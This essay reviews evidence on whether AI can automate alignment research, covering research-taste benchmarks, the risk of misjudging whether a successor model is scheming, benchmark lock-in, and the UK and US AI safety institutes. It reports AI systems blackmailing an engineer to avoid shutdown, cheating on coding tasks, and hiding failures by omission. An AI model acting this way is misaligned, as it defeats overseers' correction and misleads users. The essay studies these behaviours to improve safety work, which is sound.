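If AI can produce hundreds of research ideas, the harder part may be choosing among them. Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models can do this in *TASTE* (August 2026). They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs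 and revised their scores.

The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored one of them at least 2 points higher. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time, which is the estimate of expert accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish any other model's accuracy from chance.

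If we treat the 92 pairs as independent, the 95% range is about 50 to 70% for Fable 5 and 68 to 86% for the experts. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs include only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs.

At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all confidence levels, but 68% for judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. Most of the rise from 53% to 68% came from keeping only the confident judgements. Confident judgements had matched 59% of the time before discussion, and with samples this small, the further rise to 68% could be chance.

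Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each identify it 80% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Agreement of 68% could therefore reflect fairly good judgement, or just shared taste unrelated to which research would succeed. Shared taste is a real possibility because all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

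Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to see why people disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. More time or better writing could fix much of that. In another 44%, the researchers expected different results from an experiment, or weighed importance, novelty and difficulty differently. A longer discussion may not settle these disagreements, though running the experiment would settle some.

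Labels this noisy can still reveal a large gap between a model's judgement and the researchers'. If experienced researchers strongly prefer one proposal and a model can't predict which, people shouldn't let that model choose their research projects. The labels can't show that the preferred proposal would have led to better research, because nobody carried out both. They are also of little use for evaluating a model with better judgement than the researchers. If the labels were right 80% of the time, a model that always chose the better proposal would score only 80%.

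The models' mistakes matter for the legibility bet. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Showing models examples of the researchers' ratings helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models often used the examples as a shortcut, for instance by noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. People who publish their ratings to teach good judgement may therefore pass on their habits instead.

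Collecting the ratings wasn't especially expensive. By the schedule Baig and colleagues describe, it took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly one hour per pair in the final benchmark. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, that comes to about $13,500. A later group could afford to collect them again, but it would still need 90 hours from experienced people, who will be busy during crunch time.

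### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

AI models are better at judging short written arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that an argument is easier to judge than a conclusion. For example, philosophers can often agree that a particular objection to a moral theory misses the point, even if they never agree on whether the theory is correct.

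One of their examples is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Two of the three expert raters gave this critique 0 out of 1 overall, and the third gave it 0.05, because the first premise is only about what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 rated the critique's strength at 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it implies that all of Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true.

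Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. In August 2026, the group combined a larger version of the dataset with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Guessing would score 0, and the estimated ceiling is about 91 because the human ratings are noisy. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on the arguments dataset around August 2027.

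Opus 5 was also one of the models whose performance Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish from guessing. So far, being able to spot a bad argument doesn't seem to give a model research judgement. A model can judge an objection to a short text using little beyond the text itself, but to judge a research proposal it has to predict how an experiment will turn out and whether anyone will care about the result.

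The ceiling is also a fairly modest standard. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, so a model at the ceiling would mostly have learned to agree with Cooper. Rating a short argument took 5 to 15 minutes, far less than it would take to review a full case for deploying a new AI system. In the earlier version of the dataset, AI-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the group suspected that a model could score well partly by recognising their style.

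The ratings have already been useful to other researchers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, a paper from September 2026, used 747 of the rated critiques to test models that its authors had trained for a different purpose. This interim use came within about two months, and there will be less of it if models reach the ceiling next year.

### Errors that reviewers miss

A safety team eventually has to combine many arguments and experiments into one decision about a model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could go badly wrong at this step even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They imagine a series of AI agents in which each one helps people estimate the chance that the next is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the next agent, which then helps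 assess its own successor.

Much of this work consists of fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding how much we can infer about real use from an artificial test, as the deception team must do in its argument. Another is combining pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. Together the papers look reassuring, but they may all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence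 at all:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

The true risk is then about fifty times what it seemed, although nobody made an error in any single paper.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes because they have the same training. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. AI can also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Reviewers will also have more to read and less time for each paper.

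In most sciences, later experiments would expose many of these errors. Physicists of the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and they had time to correct the mistake through experiments and a better theory. A company that wrongly concludes that a very capable model is safe might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues mostly show how this could happen, not how often it would. The errors they cite in current models, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks, are often easy to catch. Their strongest point is about combining evidence, since it applies even when every paper is sound. Cooper and colleagues' index doesn't directly measure the ability to combine evidence, so its steady rise is only limited reassurance.

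### Carlsmith's case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in a 2025 essay, which divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve, as in the automated research on measurable failures by Chen and colleagues. Ordinary empirical science has no single number, but researchers can make predictions and run more experiments. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. Examples include philosophy, long-range forecasting, and plans for controlling AI systems that nobody can test yet.

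Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating empirical science and a much weaker one with conceptual research. But a lot of alignment research is empirical. If AI can do empirical research as well as the best human experts, it can run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, how models behave in new situations and what happens inside them. The results would help people decide when to trust AI with conceptual work. Carlsmith also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating AI's work in fields such as biology, and some of those methods should carry over to alignment.

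The main disagreement is about how much conceptual work people must do before they have AI researchers they can trust. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this will not require a major conceptual advance, but accepts that someone still has to combine the evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues regard combining the evidence as one of the tasks most likely to go wrong. Many experiments may not help if they all share an assumption, though some experiments could test that assumption directly.

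Carlsmith also points out that people trust a human colleague's research partly because they often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to get the right answer. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI system. The same argument may therefore be worth less to a safety team if an AI wrote it, at least until people understand the system better.

### Africa's forecast

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, put rough dates on several kinds of work in March 2026:

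| Category | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified technical work | Running an existing benchmark on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | For experiments on AI models, feasible by mid-2027 if recent trends continue |
| C. Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to trust a test for it | AI help roughly doubles what people can do, with no larger change within 18 months |
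| D. Conceptual and strategic judgement | Deciding which threats the field should work on | Probably last |

Running the deception benchmark falls under category A, designing its scenarios under B, and deciding what counts as deception under C. Africa thought that most research agendas get stuck at formalisation, and that AI could suggest twenty definitions but couldn't replace the person who chooses among them. The results from Baig and colleagues fit this view reasonably well, though choosing a research proposal is a different task from choosing a definition.

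Africa admitted that the quantitative evidence on formalisation was thin, and part of the forecast has already proved wrong. It predicted that mathematical work would lag behind experiments on AI models, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis eight months later, while agents were still failing at open-ended safety experiments. This makes sense if the effort needed to check the work matters more than its difficulty. It also means that categories C and D could change quickly. Africa said that better ways of checking claims about alignment would speed up both, and that reasoning and search might be able to reproduce good research taste.

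### Whether today's arguments keep their value

Even if people struggle to judge the arguments that AI writes later, that won't make a weak argument from 2026 any stronger, so arguments written now won't necessarily keep their value. Present arguments are hard to judge too. Researchers in the TASTE study initially agreed with each other at about the rate of chance, even though they were reading proposals of a kind that they work with all the time.

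There is also little benefit in making an argument early if it leads to a quick experiment. Suppose the team argues that models deceive people more often when a manager sounds impatient. Anyone could test this with Bloom in a day or two, and the July experiment suggests that a later model might well propose the same test. The argument is worth writing down if it helps someone now, but there is no particular reason to save it for automated researchers.

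One advantage of an argument published in 2026 is that critics can spend years looking for mistakes in it, whereas a safety team at crunch time might have a week to assess hundreds of new arguments. The extra time helps only if people criticise the argument and somebody records the objections. It also matters less if AI becomes a reliable judge, which could happen fairly soon for short arguments and much later for a full safety assessment.

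The other advantage is that people's mistakes may differ from an AI system's. In the example with ten papers, an eleventh that relies on the same theory would leave the risk at about 5%. An eleventh paper of the same strength that doesn't rely on the theory would halve the odds again, cutting the risk to about 2.6%. A human argument written today could be that paper, but another copy of the same AI might not be able to produce one. The human argument would be only partly independent, because later models will have learned from it during training and human researchers often share a theory too.

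The team should therefore keep its written argument short and spend more effort getting people to attack it. The team could state how it defines deception, what result would show that the benchmark doesn't work, and which objections it could not answer. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was useful because experts had vetted it, and later researchers could rely much less on a definition of deception that no critic had examined.

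It may even make sense to hold some results back for a while. To find out whether AI can do fuzzy research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished human projects that the models have not seen in training. They also suggest giving agents a project's notes and code from partway through and comparing the agents' next steps with what the people did. If the team kept its drafts and meeting notes private, it could use them for such a test. They would not be much use for this once the team had published them and developers had trained on them.

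## How existing artifacts can fix outdated framings

When the team publishes its benchmark, it also publishes a definition of deception. If the definition is poor, people may keep using it long after someone has thought of a better one, because so much later work depends on it. Critics of the legibility bet worry that this lock-in will affect automated researchers too. An old benchmark could shape later work because developers may train models to do well on it, automated researchers may copy the methods they read about, later models may absorb its ideas in training, and reviewers or companies may come to expect scores on it.

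### Benchmarks as targets

In 2025, Anthropic tested AI models from across the industry in fictional ethical dilemmas, and the models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to fix this. They first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

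Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked much better, cutting the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues think this kind of training is sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but risky for a broad one, because it hides the problem without solving much of it.

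In another dataset, which looked much less like the test, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, and the resulting model also did better in the audits.

So the old test helped the researchers find a broader fix once they stopped training on imitations of it. But they could tell the broader fix from the narrow one only by comparing results on other audits, and a developer with just one benchmark might have stopped at 1%. The automated researchers that worked on a single prompt injection benchmark had the same problem, since their method barely helped on two others.

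### What automated researchers read

Old papers also influence which methods people try. The agents in the August study mostly stayed close to published methods, but this was at most weak lock-in, because they changed methods when another scored better. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, Chen and colleagues saw them start by training models on good answers, then switch to training on pairs of better and worse answers once that proved more effective.

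The researchers also ran two agents that could use a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two agents are too few to show whether novelty helps, but it seems fairly easy to push agents away from familiar methods.

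The agents had less freedom over the benchmarks, because the researchers had already chosen which ones counted. One of the agents surveying the literature looked for known problems with the usual measures, so it might have found a criticism of how a benchmark defines deception. But an agent that read the criticism would still have had to maximise the flawed score.

Human researchers also tend to stay close to well-known work, especially in large fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared each field's list of its 50 most cited papers from one year to the next. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the predicted rank correlation between the two lists is 0.25, so the order changes a lot. At 100,000 papers a year, it is 0.74. Between those two field sizes,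 the predicted share of new papers that disrupt earlier work instead of developing it falls from 49% to 13%.

Chu and Evans suggest two reasons: overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, and new ideas arrive so fast that none gets enough attention to spread. Their analysis doesn't rule out other explanations, although field size still mattered after they controlled for the passage of time.

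Automated researchers may produce far more papers than people do, which could worsen the competition between new ideas. They should suffer less from overload, because an AI can read thousands of papers, but they may still choose from a narrow range of them. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly showed eleven models from three companies 30 random papers from a pool of 120 and let them cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the author names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts.

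The twelve most cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the models' citations, compared with the 15.6% expected from random selection. Models from different companies concentrated their citations on largely the same papers, and even the best mixture of models retained 55% of the excess concentration. Eight human experts, who completed 53 of the same tasks, showed no comparable shared preference.

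The comparison with people is fairly weak, because one expert did 41 of those 53 tasks and all 120 papers were about a single topic. The favoured papers may also have been the best. Still, a developer that runs automated researchers from several companies will probably get less variety than it expects.

There is more direct evidence that models favour famous work when they cite from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real works cited by ten models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with typical medians of 50 to 100 in those fields. Earlier studies reviewed in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that models favour highly cited and incremental research, but also more recent papers. Automated researchers might therefore be conformist without especially favouring old ideas.

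### Text about AI as training data

A later model can learn from an old artifact during training even if nobody asks it to read the artifact. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how training text about AI affects models' behavior. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. For the third, they added synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly, and for the fourth, synthetic documents about AIs behaving well. The added documents made up roughly 1% of the training text.

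The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. The bad action was tempting because it would help an AI with many different goals, for instance by letting it gain resources or avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether the effect would spread. The models chose the bad action this often:

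| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples did modest harm, which didn't extend to the other questions. The good examples had a large effect, including on the other questions. Much of the difference survived further training meant to make the models helpful and safe. After that training, when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had a clearer idea of the behaviour that the later training discouraged. A paper about how AI might deceive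 people therefore won't necessarily make later models more deceptive.

Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training Anthropic's models on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

It is unclear how far this applies to research framings. Tice and colleagues used small models and simple two-choice questions, and trained only one model per condition. Their filter removed science fiction along with safety research, so their results don't show how much the safety papers contributed. They also measured which actions a model would choose, and training text might not affect a model's choice of research concepts in the same way.

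Developers may also be able to counteract a bad influence late in training. Adding good examples only at the end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After the safety training, the model that saw them only at the end chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout. The commentary *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* speculates that early influences may also fade sooner in more capable models, which learn more from the rest of their training.

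### Benchmarks that everyone expects

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how unequally papers on each of 133 machine learning tasks, such as face recognition, used the available datasets between 2015 and 2020. The Gini coefficient they used is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, about what you would get if five datasets had 58, 20, 10, 7 and 5 uses. After controlling for the size and age of each task's research community, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period.

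Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks even though datasets made for their own task were available. In the median task community, people working on the task had created 62.5% of the datasets in use, but borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of the use. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers tested their models on a dataset made for image generation. Across the whole field, twelve institutions had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all uses.

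Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration on a few benchmarks is healthy, since people need a shared benchmark to compare their results. But researchers gain credibility from doing well on a famous benchmark, even if another would suit their problem better. Companies use the same benchmarks to decide whether an algorithm is ready for real use. A law or company policy that names a benchmark would make that benchmark even harder to drop.

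Language research relied less on borrowed datasets, which accounted for 27.4% of use in the median community, and concentration rose less over time. Koch and colleagues suggest this may be because language datasets are easier to make. If so, making datasets easier to regenerate should weaken lock-in. They also suggest that larger communities may be more coherent, and their data don't show which explanation is correct.

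### Why people might keep a bad benchmark

A critic who expects old benchmarks to be easy to remake, yet harmful for years, needs to explain why nobody would replace them. Several explanations are plausible, but cheap AI labour undermines some of them.

One reason outdated framings persist is that people reuse whatever already exists. Downloading an old benchmark takes even less effort than asking an AI for a new one, and an agent that starts by searching the literature will find the old one first. This seems like a weak cause of lock-in, because a single instruction to build a new test could overcome it.

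Coordination is a bigger obstacle. If five developers report scores on the old benchmark, one that switches to a new benchmark can no longer compare its results with the other four. Automated researchers could help here as well, by running all five models on both benchmarks and publishing the results. That wouldn't work for models that developers have withdrawn, and reviewers might still ask for the old score.

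Training could preserve an old framing because a model may use it without anyone deciding that it should. Late training might correct the framing, as it corrected behaviour in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but only if developers know what needs correcting.

The most serious cause is that people may not notice the flaw. Regeneration often starts from the old definition, so it copies the flaw into the new benchmark. A tool like Bloom can turn a description of deception into 300 fresh scenarios, but they will all leave out whatever the description leaves out. Tice and colleagues likewise had Claude Opus 4.5 write their questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety, targeting the risks that each source discusses. This was a sensible way to cover many known risks, but it probably wouldn't produce a question about a risk that none of the sources mention.

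The critic can therefore believe without contradiction that test items are easy to remake and that a bad definition may last. But this narrows the objection, because it no longer applies to the scenarios that would have taken up most of the team's year.

### A definition that ignores omissions

Chen and colleagues defined deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. Their audit tested for the same behaviour in new situations, so it could expose a method that worked only on familiar questions. But it wasn't designed to detect deception outside that definition.

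Suppose the team adopts this definition, and a coding agent runs 20 checks on a program, three of which fail. The agent reports that 17 checks passed, which is true, and the user concludes that the program works. The benchmark scores the report as honest.

Now suppose that an agent misleads users in 100 of every 1,000 jobs, with false statements in 60 and omissions in 40. A developer trains it until it makes false statements in only 6. In half of the other 54 jobs, the agent has become honest, but in the remaining 27 it now leaves out the bad news:

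| Jobs per 1,000 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | 60 | 6 |
| Misleading omissions | 40 | 67 |
| **Total** | **100** | **73** |

The benchmark shows a 90% reduction in deception, but the real reduction is 27%. If the developer asks an AI to build a new benchmark from the same definition, the new benchmark will probably show about 90% too. The developer could easily mistake this for independent confirmation.

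Testing what the user believed afterwards would catch omissions. Someone reading complete records of the agent's work, including the failed checks, might catch them too. Both methods are easy once someone has thought of omissions, and AI labour could then apply the new test to thousands of jobs.

The team can't avoid the problem by building nothing, because developers would then use an existing benchmark that may have the same gap. M, the expected harm from misdirection in the earlier formula, should therefore count only the harm beyond what existing benchmarks would cause. If the team's benchmark includes omissions and the alternatives don't, M could be negative.

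### Why better concepts might last

The idea that AI may stick with existing concepts can also support almost the opposite conclusion, that it is worth improving those concepts now. The Forethought researchers who proposed postponing many questions made an exception for work on better concepts for this reason. In the deception example, defining deception to include omissions today might lead thousands of later experiments to test for them.

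This argument and the critic's both depend on automated researchers mostly accepting the concepts they inherit. If AI soon becomes good at devising its own concepts, a definition written today will have little lasting effect, good or bad. A critic who expects framings to persist should therefore want people to do some conceptual work early, as long as that work is likely to improve on what exists.

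That condition is hard to meet. If the team has a 60% chance of improving the usual definition and a 40% chance of making it worse by the same amount, the expected gain is only a fifth of that from a certain improvement. One commenter on the Forethought piece doubted that such foundational work was worth doing, because it is slow and hard to evaluate. Fixing a specific gap, such as the definition's failure to cover omissions, seems safer than inventing a new theory of deception, since people can check whether the new definition catches cases that the old one missed.

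### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is for the team to write a page listing the benchmark's assumptions: it counts only false statements, tests short conversations, and assumes the model is talking to a person instead of another AI. This might take a day. An automated researcher surveying the literature could then find the page, but somebody would still have to give it permission to change the benchmark. The team also can't list assumptions it doesn't know it is making.

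An expiry date would force people to look for those. The team could announce that nobody should rely on the benchmark after 2027 unless someone has reviewed it. The review would take skilled people away from other work, and replacing the benchmark would make it harder to see whether models had improved. Running the old and new versions together for a few months would help with the comparison but would roughly double the cost of testing during that time. A fixed date might also retire a benchmark that still works, so a scheduled review may be better than an automatic withdrawal.

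Withdrawing a dataset doesn't always stop people from using it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that went offline in June 2019, after the *Financial Times* had reported on it. The dataset and versions derived from it were still available for download in 2020, and researchers were still using them in papers. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) describes a different approach, keeping a dataset public but discouraging people from using it in practice. The Boston house prices dataset is handled this way, so researchers can still reproduce old results and study its social bias. For the deception benchmark, adding a clear warning to the original page would take almost no effort, though copies elsewhere might not include it.

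The team could also use several rival definitions. One might count false statements, another misleading omissions, and a third any answer that leaves the user with a false belief. An AI could write the scenarios, so most of the extra cost would be human labelling. At five minutes per conversation, labelling 300 conversations would take 25 hours for one definition and up to 75 hours for three. At $150 an hour, that is $3,750 for one and up to $11,250 for three. Labelling the same conversations under all three definitions would probably save some of that time and would show where the definitions disagree.

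Three scores are harder to use than one, and a company might advertise only the most flattering one. Averaging them would hide the disagreements that make rival definitions useful. The team could instead publish two of the tests for developers to train against and keep the third hidden to check the results. In the example, a hidden test of what users believed would have shown a 27% improvement where the public test showed 90%. But someone would have to run the hidden test for every developer, and outsiders couldn't check it for flaws.

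## Institutions and trust

A team with one year of funding would struggle to run a hidden deception test for every developer and get people to believe the results, but a government institute or an established nonprofit might manage it. Some critics of the legibility bet would therefore spend the year building institutions and trust, which they expect to last longer than a dataset.

### What AI could draft

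Suppose the team decides to found a small institute that tests models for deception. AI could write most of the paperwork in a day, but other people would still have to agree to it or put it into practice:

| Part of the institute | What AI could produce quickly | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A draft law or charter | Ministers, legislators or a board have to adopt it |
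| Staff | Job descriptions and a shortlist | Skilled people have to take the jobs and learn to work together |
| Budget | Costings and a funding application | A treasury or a donor has to pay, usually every year |
| Procedures | Testing protocols and confidentiality rules | Staff have to practise them, and companies have to accept them |
| Relationships | Briefings and letters | Developers and officials have to learn from repeated dealings that the institute keeps its word |

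AI may eventually do much of the staff's work, but it can't consent on behalf of a minister or a company. Such consent can come quickly, though. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a body created in 2023 with £100 million, delegated authority and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister. When Hogarth arrived that June, the responsible department employed one researcher on frontier AI, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a team with more than 50 years' combined experience.

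The government taskforce assembled a testing team in 11 weeks, which is awkward for the critics because it suggests that building such teams may be able to wait too. But that speed depended on slower work that others had done earlier. The taskforce hired people who had learned their skills over years at places like DeepMind and Redwood Research. It also worked with ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

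### Cotra on long lead times

In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, suggested choosing early work by asking what AI systems at crunch time will be relatively worst at. Those systems will understand the situation better than anyone does now and will work much faster, so people today can help most with things that inherently take a long time to set up.

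Cotra's examples included physical infrastructure, such as facilities for defence against biological threats, and social consensus. For example, the US and China might agree to slow AI down somewhat and use a lot of AI labour on the problems it creates. Cotra thought such an idea takes years to become familiar enough for leaders to think of asking AI to work out the details. AI could help find terms that suit both countries and ways to enforce them, but people from both sides would probably still have to meet, agree and ratify the result.

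Cotra also wanted governments to start adopting AI early, because red tape might otherwise leave regulators with "horses and buggies" while companies drive fast cars. Private organisations have similar problems. At Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Cotra then worked (now called Coefficient Giving), a junior employee usually proposed a grant and two to four layers of managers considered it. Cotra said that spending a billion dollars on AI labour would need a different decision process, but didn't know what it would look like.

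This advice doesn't clearly favour institutions over artifacts. People would learn about the treaty idea partly by reading arguments for it. One of Cotra's main projects as a grantmaker was a call for proposals that led to $25 million in grants for benchmarks of AI agents. A benchmark can also have a long lead time if developers need two years to agree to use it.

An early start also helps only if the institution still exists when people need it. The UK and US government AI safety institutes are useful tests of this, since both are about three years old and have changed their names.

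### The UK institute

In November 2023 the UK government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called the taskforce's work a "permanent feature" and promised funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much public money. The institute was not a regulator and had no responsibility for decisions to release models. The leading AI companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, but the government still had to ask them to extend this to the institute.

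The founding paper set four priorities for testing: dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, loss of control (including AI systems that deceive their operators), and the effect of AI on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination).

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that it would gain a team on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that other programmes in the department dealt with bias (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

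That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. Perhaps the institute had done little work on bias, in which case Kyle was roughly right about the work but wrong about the mandate. Either way, a minister could change the mandate just by announcing it. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported some objections. AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected instead to the institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. It saw this as a turn towards using AI in defence, which carries its own risks.

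Most of the rest survived two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party. According to DSIT (2026), the AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employs over 100 technical staff and has access agreements with the major developers. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and still studies alignment and control, so work on the deception team's subject continues. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October, nearly two years of funding at that rate.

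The institute's leaders have been less permanent. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, played a leading role in setting it up. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would leave the full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and stay on as vice-chair. Adam Beaumont had earlier served as interim director, and by late November the institute had two new directors.

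After three years, the institute has far more staff and experience than it started with, but it still has no power to make companies cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective but warn that its way of working is under threat because it relies on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

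### The US institute

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Under President Trump, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick's explanation, as quoted by CIO Dive, was that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security.

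The centre kept its place in the government. NIST (2025) described it as the AI industry's main US government contact for testing and joint research. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie thought the centre had kept its core mission under a new name and credited this to support from both parties.

But the announcement narrowed the remit. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and investigate foreign influence through adversaries'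 AI systems.

The word "demonstrable" could matter a lot to the deception team. It is fairly easy to demonstrate that a model can break into a computer network, but much harder to demonstrate that it would deceive its overseers only when the stakes were high, so an official could reasonably leave out the second risk. A convincing benchmark might persuade the official to include it, and the institution's priorities would then depend on the artifact.

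Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, and both kept working on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Subjects that interest national security officials seem to have lasted best. Two related cases are too few to estimate how often institutions change course.

Someone who spent a year from late 2023 persuading the UK institute to test AI for bias would have lost most of the benefit when Kyle changed the remit. If they had published a bias benchmark instead, other researchers could still be using it today. For someone working on chemical weapons, the institute would probably have been the better choice, because governments can test for those risks using secret knowledge that nobody would put in a public dataset.

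### The White House accord

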